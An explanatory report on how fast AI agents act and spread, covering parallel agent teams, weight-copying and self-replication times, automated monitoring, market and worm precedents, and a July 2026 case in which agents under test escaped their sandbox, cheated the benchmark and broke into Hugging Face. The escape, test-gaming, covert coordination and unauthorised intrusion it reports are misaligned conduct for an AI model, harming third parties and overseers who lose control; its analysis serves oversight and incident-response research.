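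In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made a more modest forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He expected the models of 2030 to process words about five times as fast as people, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times, and thought that paying more for computing could raise this to 125 times. People speak at around 150 words a minute and may think two or three times faster. At 3,600 words a minute, the leading models of autumn 2026 already exceed his central estimate, and Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second, or about 34,000 words a minute, is roughly 75 to 225 times as fast as a person. These speeds cover only text generation, and an agent also has to wait for other programs, such as compilers, to run.

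## Parallel work, copying and coordination among many agents

An operator with spare chips can start more instances of a model within seconds, because the weights are already in the chips' memory and one loaded set can serve many instances. Running the model somewhere else takes longer, because somebody has to copy the weights to new hardware that can run them. Neither step makes the agents work together, so a hundred agents that start on the same job without dividing it up may do the same work a hundred times.

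Shutting down a company's servers stops every instance on them, whether there are ten or ten thousand, but it doesn't stop a copy of the weights that is running elsewhere. Warnings that AI systems could "multiply" often don't distinguish between running more instances on the same servers and copying the weights to other machines.

### Dividing a job

Amdahl's law, which gave the benefit of faster text generation, also gives the benefit of more agents. If n agents can divide a share p of a job evenly among themselves, and one agent has to do the rest alone, the job becomes faster by a factor of

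1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 90 of those hours are work that can be split among many agents. With 1,000 agents, the split part takes just over five minutes but the rest still takes ten hours, so the whole job gets done about 9.9 times as fast. Adding more agents can't raise the speed-up above 10 times.

| Share of the job that agents can divide | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
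|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Some steps take a fixed time no matter how many agents work on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports two examples from Anthropic: even a very capable AI system can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows.

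Amdahl's law limits the speedup of a single job, so it does little to limit harm that consists of many separate acts. A thousand agents that each try to defraud a different bank customer have no work to divide and no results to combine, so they can make a thousand times as many attempts as one agent in the same time.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of one to five agents on programming jobs. Each job had 20 subtasks, which the researchers assigned to agents in advance in the first experiment. When 18 of the subtasks were independent, teams finished about 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 3.6 times for a team of five. When 16 of the subtasks depended on one another, extra agents made almost no difference.

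### The 11-day port of Bun

In a much larger job, dozens of closely supervised agents translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, did this with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

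The work ran from 3 May 2026 until Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May. He used about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The model usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the agents were about 33 times as fast, measured from the start of the work to the merge. The year is his own estimate, and his employer sells the model, so the factor is less reliable than one from a timed comparison. The finished code had 19 known new faults, which the project's team has since fixed.

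The agents spent only about two of the 11 days translating, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* This stage was easy to divide because different agents could translate different files, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the translated code worked at first, and the agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 16,000 compilation errors. After the first run of the automated tests, they needed another three and a half days to get the Linux version to pass, and almost a day more for the Windows version. Some tests kept failing in later runs, until a final run on 14 May passed on all six platforms.

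About two minutes into the first full attempt, the agents began to interfere with one another's unfinished changes in a shared folder. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, a single slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes.

Counting agents can exaggerate how much work they are doing. The port used 690 million output tokens, an average of about 726 per second over the 11 days. Nine agents generating text without a break at 80 tokens per second would have produced about the same amount. Sumner writes in one place that the number of agents peaked at 64, and in another that 64 agents ran for the whole 11 days. If they did, they must have spent most of that time waiting or running tools.

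### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's September Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the figure covers the company's most-used internal platform, so the total may have been higher.

An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which is roughly 21,000 in the month, or one every two minutes. A person spending one second on each decision would need almost 32 years without a break to check a billion of them.

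People see only a tiny part of this activity. A second system, which analyses past agent activity, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic's detection time therefore depends mainly on how well its software picks out the important cases, and hiring more reviewers would change little unless it hired thousands.

Human attention also limits how much useful work the agents can contribute. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their working week. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic and connects the problem to Amdahl's law.

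METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that there can be a large gap between having more agents and making faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

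METR considered the employees' ratings very weak evidence, and noted that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Outsiders can't properly check METR's own estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before the report was published. Both numbers concern the pace of AI progress, so neither measures how quickly 30,000 agents could do something else, such as send messages or move money.

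### Copying weights to new hardware

An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the connection speed. The table assumes the connection runs at full speed throughout.

| Connection speed | Time to transfer one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 h 13 min |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 h 13 min |
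| 10 gigabits per second | 13 min 20 s |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1 min 20 s |

If each running copy sent the weights to another machine at 10 gigabits per second, and a suitable machine were always available, the number of copies would double about every 13 minutes. One copy would become 1,024 in two hours and 13 minutes.

The assumption that enough machines are waiting is unrealistic. Nvidia's H200, a common data center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights needs at least eight of them, and the 1,024 copies would need at least 8,192. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $590,000 a day. Someone would also need an account with a provider that has enough free chips. Large orders can attract attention, and providers may check a customer's identity or limit how much a new customer can rent.

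If obtaining each new set of chips took a day, the number of copies would double every 24 hours and 13 minutes and reach 1,024 in ten days. Cutting the connection speed to a tenth would only raise that to eleven days. Network speed therefore matters little when getting hardware is the slow step.

Smaller models are easier to copy. A 10-gigabyte model takes eight seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and can run on a good gaming computer, though it is likely to be much less capable than a larger one. Computer worms can spread even faster because they are usually tiny and run on ordinary machines.

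Bandwidth can become the main limit if a company restricts it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced controls on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, transferring one terabyte out would take more than nine days. Its staff would have that long to notice and stop the transfer. The limit wouldn't help with open-weight models.

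The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can do the tasks needed to replicate themselves. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute ran the tests in controlled, simplified settings and cautioned that success there doesn't mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions. In an earlier account, from April 2025, it reported that models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

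The success rate on separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing them all in a row. If replication took five independent steps that each succeeded 60% of the time, all five would succeed only about 8% of the time. A model that could retry failed steps would do better. The tests predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so 60% is probably too low for current models in the same settings. None of these figures gives a doubling time, because they don't include how long each success takes.

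### When communication cancels the gain

In their second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks and talk to each other. The median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times when the researchers had assigned the subtasks.

The agents overwrote each other's files and attempted subtasks before their teammates had finished the work those subtasks depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The agents also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. Communication can grow quickly with the size of a group, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents form ten pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If everyone communicates only with a leader, 1,000 agents need just 999 connections.

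When agents chose their own subtasks, the others could pick up unfinished work if one was slow. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average fell from 2.64 seconds to 1.42, but this didn't make up for the time lost elsewhere.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) also find in *SquidAgent* that groups of agents often take longer than one agent, and attribute this to two kinds of extra work. Each new agent has to reconstruct context that the agent assigning the tasks already has, such as earlier decisions. Results that don't fit together then have to be reconciled. SquidAgent accounts for this extra work before dividing a task. It estimates the extra work in tokens, because language models predict how much text a task will need more reliably than how long it will take. On average it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

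Better communication can also recover much of the lost time. *MPAC* (2026) tested rules for coordinating agents that review connected parts of a program. The time agents spent waiting for each other or redoing work fell from 68.65 seconds to 3.02, and the whole review became 4.8 times as fast, finishing in under half a minute. Thinking time barely changed, from 63 seconds to 57. These must be totals for all the agents, since 57 seconds is longer than the whole review. The gain therefore came from letting the agents think at the same time and removing the waits between them.

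Measuring time per character of code can hide a slowdown. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), agents working in parallel produced code 11 to 52% faster per character on five of six tasks, but they wrote 82 to 189% more code than agents working in sequence. The paper attributes the apparent slowdowns to the extra code and finds that coordination itself slowed the agents only on tasks with closely connected parts. This distinction is useful for designing such a system, but a response has to come before the agents finish, and writing extra code delays that too.

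Most of these experiments used short programming tasks, so they can't establish how well hundreds of agents would coordinate over days. The July 2026 break-in, which involved roughly 1,200 agents, provides better evidence about groups of that size.

How a group coordinates may also affect how easily people can stop it. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that a computer system with one coordinator has a single point of failure, while a system without one keeps working better when parts of it fail. They didn't test this by removing agents from their teams. If the same is true of AI agents, responders might be able to halt a fast, centrally organised group by stopping its leader. They might have to find every agent in a group without a leader, though such a group might also work more slowly.

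## Automated trading and computer worms

For decades, software on stock exchanges and computer networks has acted faster than the people responsible for it. The older cases below involved programs that followed fixed rules, not AI agents, and some of the programs were tiny. Investigators later reconstructed these events to the minute or even the second, so the cases show clearly what happens when software acts much faster than people.

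### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline and analyses the trading in the E-mini.

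| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:32 to 14:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 14:40 to 15:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 14:40 |
| 14:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
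| 14:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The selling program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other traders bought and sold more. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down.

Fast traders couldn't absorb the sales. Kirilenko and colleagues found that intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, or 8% of what the fund wanted to sell. People still disagree about how much the fund's program was to blame. The market data company Nanex argues that the program never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, while another analysis cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that about half of its orders were of that kind.

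A safeguard installed beforehand paused trading in the E-mini without a human decision, about 13 and a half minutes after the selling began. The pause lasted only five seconds. The price stabilised straight afterwards, which suggests the pause helped, though buyers might have returned anyway. The pause didn't protect individual shares, which trade on many exchanges, and some of the most extreme trades came later.

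People did most of their work after the crash. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades whose prices were 60% or more off, so some of the harm could still be reversed hours after prices had recovered. Working out the cause took far longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full report to 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

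### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in US-listed shares. The SEC's enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the company lost more than $460 million because of a software fault.

From 27 July, Knight's staff installed new trading software on its servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disabled that check. The new software reused the signal that had once activated the old code.

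The first sign came at about 08:01 Eastern time on 1 August, when an internal system started sending automatic emails about an error. It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 09:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up, but the account holding it also collected positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the large one came from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

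While the technology team looked for the fault, Knight stayed connected to the market. At some point in the next 45 minutes, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That activated the old code on those servers too, and the losses grew. The order gives no exact time for this attempt and no account of how Knight stopped the trading at about 10:15.

By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades per second. Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. The response took about 45 minutes from the market's opening, or two and a quarter hours from the first email.

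Senior staff could see something was wrong as soon as the market opened. Trying to identify the cause delayed them, as in the RAND exercise on a cyberattack of unknown origin. But Knight didn't need to know the cause to disconnect the system. It had no procedure telling staff when to do that, so they tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

An automatic cut-off would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew at an average rate that would have taken them past $2 million in about a second. Another Knight trading group already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

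### Trading pauses, price bands and order cut-offs

US markets use trading pauses, price bands and order cut-offs. A trading pause stops trades for a set time. A price band blocks trades outside a permitted range and lets the rest continue. An order cut-off stops an order at the broker, before it reaches the market.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini safeguard, as of 2010 | A chain of automatic orders would move the price more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent | 5-second pause |
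| First single-stock pause, 2010 | An S&P 500 share moves 10% or more within five minutes | 5-minute pause |
| Price bands, since 2013 | The price reaches the edge of a band, usually 5% around the recent average for large companies and 10% for most others | No trades outside the band, and a 5-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide pause, since 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15-minute pause, except late in the day |
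| Market-wide closure, since 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous day's close | No trading for the rest of the day |
| Broker's order cut-off, since 2011 | An order would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance, or looks like an error or duplicate | The broker's software rejects the order |

During the E-mini's five-second pause, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry any out. The pause was long enough for trading programs to place new orders but far too short for a committee to meet. The exchange then set a new starting price through an auction, as it did each morning.

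The single-stock pause was a direct response to the Flash Crash. About 30 S&P 500 companies had met its 10% threshold that day, according to Gordon's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’* (2010). The pause was a pilot scheme, and the price bands later replaced it.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires order cut-offs. Each broker chooses its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was fully in force eight months before Knight's loss, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012. In its internal reviews, Knight had never considered what would happen if the part of its system that sent orders to the market malfunctioned. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

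Evidence on whether trading pauses help is mixed. The 7% threshold for market-wide pauses stopped US trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, for 15 minutes each time. A working group of exchanges and other firms judged that the pauses had worked as intended, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without them. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Pauses in some securities made it harder to price others.

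In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. One possible cause is what economists call the magnet effect. As prices approach a threshold, investors hurry to sell before the market closes, which can deepen the fall that the rule was meant to interrupt.

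### Payments and trading by AI agents

An AI agent based on a language model is slow compared with trading software. At 80 tokens per second, it can write about 300 words during a five-second pause, which is enough to reconsider a decision, but it couldn't approve 1,500 trades a second one by one. To trade that fast, it would have to use a conventional program and supervise it, much as Knight's staff did.

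AI agents can already trade without a person approving each order. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and four lost money. If an agent trades US shares through a broker, the market access rule applies to its orders, but the rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency exchanges that fall outside securities law.

Payment systems for agents have started to include limits too. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a way to buy from some online shops within ChatGPT, with the user confirming each purchase. In the same month Google proposed a standard that lets a user sign an instruction in advance, for example to buy concert tickets below a certain price, which the agent can carry out alone. This kind of pre-authorisation limits what an agent can spend with the user's consent, but it doesn't help if an agent has obtained somebody's banking password.

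How long people have to reverse a payment depends on the payment system:

| Transaction | Time from order to settlement | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| US share trade | One business day after the trade | Exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades |
| Card payment | Usually a few days | The cardholder can often dispute it for months |
| Instant bank transfer in euros | 10 seconds | Usually only with the recipient's cooperation |
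| Bitcoin payment | About 10 minutes for a first confirmation, often an hour for large sums | Practically none once the network has confirmed it |

Slow settlement doesn't guarantee that mistaken trades can be cancelled. Settlement took three days at the time of Knight's accident, but the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest. An instant transfer that takes ten seconds leaves no time for a person to respond, so any check has to happen before the money moves.

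### SQL Slammer

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated its growth from traffic reaching several monitored networks.

In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that rate, one infected machine would become about 130 after a minute and nearly 18,000 after two. The worm's activity peaked after about three minutes, when its own traffic began to clog the networks. It infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted almost 75,000 infected machines, which they consider a minimum.

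Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick for people reacting early on a Saturday. The blocks relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking was also unusually easy, because the traffic was simple to recognise and used a network port that few important services needed. If the worm had used the same port as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm did.

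The congestion Slammer caused disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre, even though the worm contained no instructions to destroy anything. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a journal article by the same team, reports that nobody had found the first infected machine or the worm's author. The team considered a worm that stopped spreading after ten minutes and then lay dormant. Just identifying such an attack would probably have taken hours or days. The team concluded that defences against fast worms have to be automatic.

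Although people had only a few minutes to stop the outbreak once it began, they had already had about six months to prevent it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw by July 2002, and machines with the patch were safe.

### How WannaCry stopped

The WannaCry worm began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017. It encrypted files on the computers it reached and demanded payment to restore them. It hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. It largely stopped spreading about seven hours after it started.

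The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to study the worm's spread, as he often did with such programs. He learned only afterwards that the worm was programmed to shut down if the address responded, so registering it had stopped most new copies from doing harm.

One person had halted a worldwide outbreak by buying a web address, without authority over any of the infected machines. Planners can't count on a similar shutdown, because this one depended on an instruction that the worm's creators didn't need to include, and versions without it appeared within days. The shutdown didn't restore encrypted files, and the health service needed about a week to deal with the disruption. As with Slammer, a patch was available before the outbreak, in this case for almost two months.

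### Why a small program spreads faster than a large model

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the size of 60 words of English text. The addressing information it needed to cross the internet brought it to 404 bytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in about 32 millionths of a second. Copying a one-terabyte AI model over the same connection takes more than 22 hours.

Slammer's small size only partly explains its speed. Code Red, an earlier worm, was about ten times as large, but the number of machines it had infected took 37 minutes to double, roughly 260 times as long as for Slammer. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each machine before infecting it. Slammer sent copies without waiting, so its speed depended only on how much data the connection could carry.

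Slammer also needed almost nothing from the machines it infected, which were already running the faulty software and could all run the worm. A large model needs several specialised chips, and obtaining them can take longer than copying the weights, so such a model can't double every 8.5 seconds as Slammer did, however fast it generates text.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's accident is probably the most useful precedent for a company that runs AI agents. Knight's employees noticed the problem almost at once and had full control of the system, but the company still lost hundreds of millions of dollars because staff tried to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the system. People supervising thousands of agents could easily make the same mistake. A rule for when to disconnect before diagnosing, and a limit that software enforces without human action, would reduce that risk,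 as they would have at Knight.

Limits of this kind are harder to write for AI agents than for markets. A price or a position is a single number that everyone agrees how to measure. An agent's spending and number of requests are also easy to measure, but no similar number shows whether it is deceiving a customer or looking for a way out of a test. Automatic triggers for AI systems must therefore rely on measurable proxies for the behaviour people want to stop, and will sometimes miss it.

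All E-mini trading also took place on one exchange, which could pause it all at once. A company is in a similar position if all its agents run on its own servers. No single operator can pause all the copies of an open-weight model running on thousands of unrelated machines.

The older programs also didn't react to the people trying to stop them. Knight's software kept sending orders in the same way, and WannaCry stopped every time its shutdown condition was met. A capable agent might detect that payments above a certain amount trigger a check, and split a large payment into smaller ones. Defences that worked against fixed programs may therefore work less well against agents, especially agents that have encountered them a few times.

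Large models are slower to copy because of their size, but an agent can also write and start small conventional programs, which run at their own speed on any machine that supports them. Shutting down the agent wouldn't necessarily stop those programs, so responders might have to deal with both.

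## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, timed on both sides

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can find and use security flaws. In each task, an agent must attack a program in a particular way and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have not been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face together.

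OpenAI's technical report gives times for both the agents and the company's staff. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, checked the agents' side in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 of model use and could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation stopped at 13 July and didn't cover OpenAI's response, so the timings for OpenAI's staff come almost entirely from OpenAI.

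The table combines these accounts with Hugging Face's. All times are in UTC, and those marked "about" are approximate.

| Time | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in an internal software store | |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents use the store to reach outside systems | Around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
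| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the store | |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4 July, late | The agents' activity makes the store crash | |
| 5 July, 19:50 | | OpenAI has opened a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | | OpenAI brings a rebuilt store online |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the new test runs start work | OpenAI has approved the restart |
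| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares access keys belonging to Hugging Face users | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract confidential information from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once | |
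| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face machines | |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's last recovered action takes place at 14:14 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents are attacking OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
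| 20 July | | The two companies discover that their cases are connected |
| 23, 25 and 29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the models involved in stages |

### How 1,200 agents came to work together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new test runs, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board. By the end of 13 July, they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 580 an hour. A person spending ten seconds on each would have needed 194 hours to review them all.

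Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages to the board. Within the first hour, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the target program, and another confirmed within hours that it worked.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have cheated and passed the test without attacking anyone, by simply submitting these flags. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

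*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a slightly different explanation from Hugging Face, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Both motives appear in the transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail.

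About 700 agents took part in the attack. Early on 11 July, roughly 20% of the agents active on the board were involved. After one agent shared a method that worked, the share rose to over 90%. Some agents became coordinators and gave the others separate jobs. While one coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

Agents also failed to coordinate at times, overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to wait. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied.

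### How fast the attack was

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The records came from logs in one outside system that the agents used, so the true number of actions was probably higher. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds.

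A small team of people could type commands at that rate for a while, but the agents could try many approaches at once, for days, without a break. According to Fortune (2026), most of the recovered actions failed. Even so, the agents went from their first command on a single Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

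The agents' failed attempts also made the attack harder to spot. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems, and that the successful attempts were hidden among the failed ones. Running many attempts in parallel therefore sped up the attack and slowed its detection.

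Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think something outside the agents ended their runs before they had used up their budgets. Activity then fell sharply, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code on 13 July. Because so many other agents stopped at the same time, nobody can tell how much losing the coordinators mattered. Hugging Face was also responding to a weakened attack, and its response might have taken longer against the full group.

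### Hugging Face's response

The agents extracted confidential information from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and within 26 minutes they had posted working keys to the company's production systems on their board. Staff could hardly have responded quickly enough to prevent these first losses. But they had about eleven and a half hours to stop the agents from running their own commands, which would have prevented much of what followed.

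The response took 57 hours and 36 minutes, from that first loss of information to the last recovered action on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week." If that means Monday 13 July, detection took at least 43 hours, and the other stages together took less than 15.

The weekend probably contributed to the delay. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day. Several events in this case fell on weekends: OpenAI's alert on Saturday 27 June, the software store's crash on Saturday 4 July (a US public holiday), and the alert on Sunday 19 July.

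Hugging Face also used AI in its response. Software that uses a language model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed the attackers' logs in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. This analysis helped the company understand the attack after the damage had started, but didn't shorten the two days that passed before anybody noticed. Hugging Face nevertheless presents it as matching the attackers' speed. Staff had to switch to an open-weight model because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands.

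Hugging Face locked the agents out before it knew who was running them. It was right not to wait, since finding out took another week. But it could only block the agents from its own systems. It couldn't end the test runs, which continued at OpenAI for another six days.

Some of the harm was permanent, because nobody can reverse the copying of private data. But Fortune reports that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud systems with a setting that only simulates the result. If they had deleted data, Hugging Face would also have had to restore it.

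### OpenAI's response in five stages

OpenAI's response time can be measured from several signs. The table measures it from 00:06 on 8 July, when agents reached the internet from the rebuilt software store, because this is the first clear sign of the escape that led to the break-in.

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents reach the internet (8 July, 00:06) | The monitoring tool raises an alert (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 12 h |
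| Attribution | The alert (19 July, 12:03) | Staff trace it to ExploitGym | At most 5 h 34 min |
| Decision | Staff trace the alert to ExploitGym | Staff decide to stop the test | At most 5 h 34 min, including attribution |
| Execution | Staff start stopping test runs (19 July, 17:37) | OpenAI has blocked all new runs (20 July) | 6 to 30 h |
| Taking effect | OpenAI has blocked all new runs (20 July) | All work with the main model's family is reported shut down (23 July) | About 3 days |

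OpenAI gives no separate times for attribution and decision, so only their combined length is known. That length also includes any time before somebody read the alert and any time between the decision and the first stop. Detection took about three quarters of the total of 15 to 16 days. By the time the alert came, the agents had already gained and lost access to Hugging Face.

Stopping the test was much quicker than stopping the models. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more saved version, which they had missed because it was little used. The response took about 12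 days to the first stops and about three weeks to the last shutdown.

Attributing the Hugging Face break-in took longer than attributing the alert. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how they found out. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen access keys found in OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled keys because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found an OpenAI server name.

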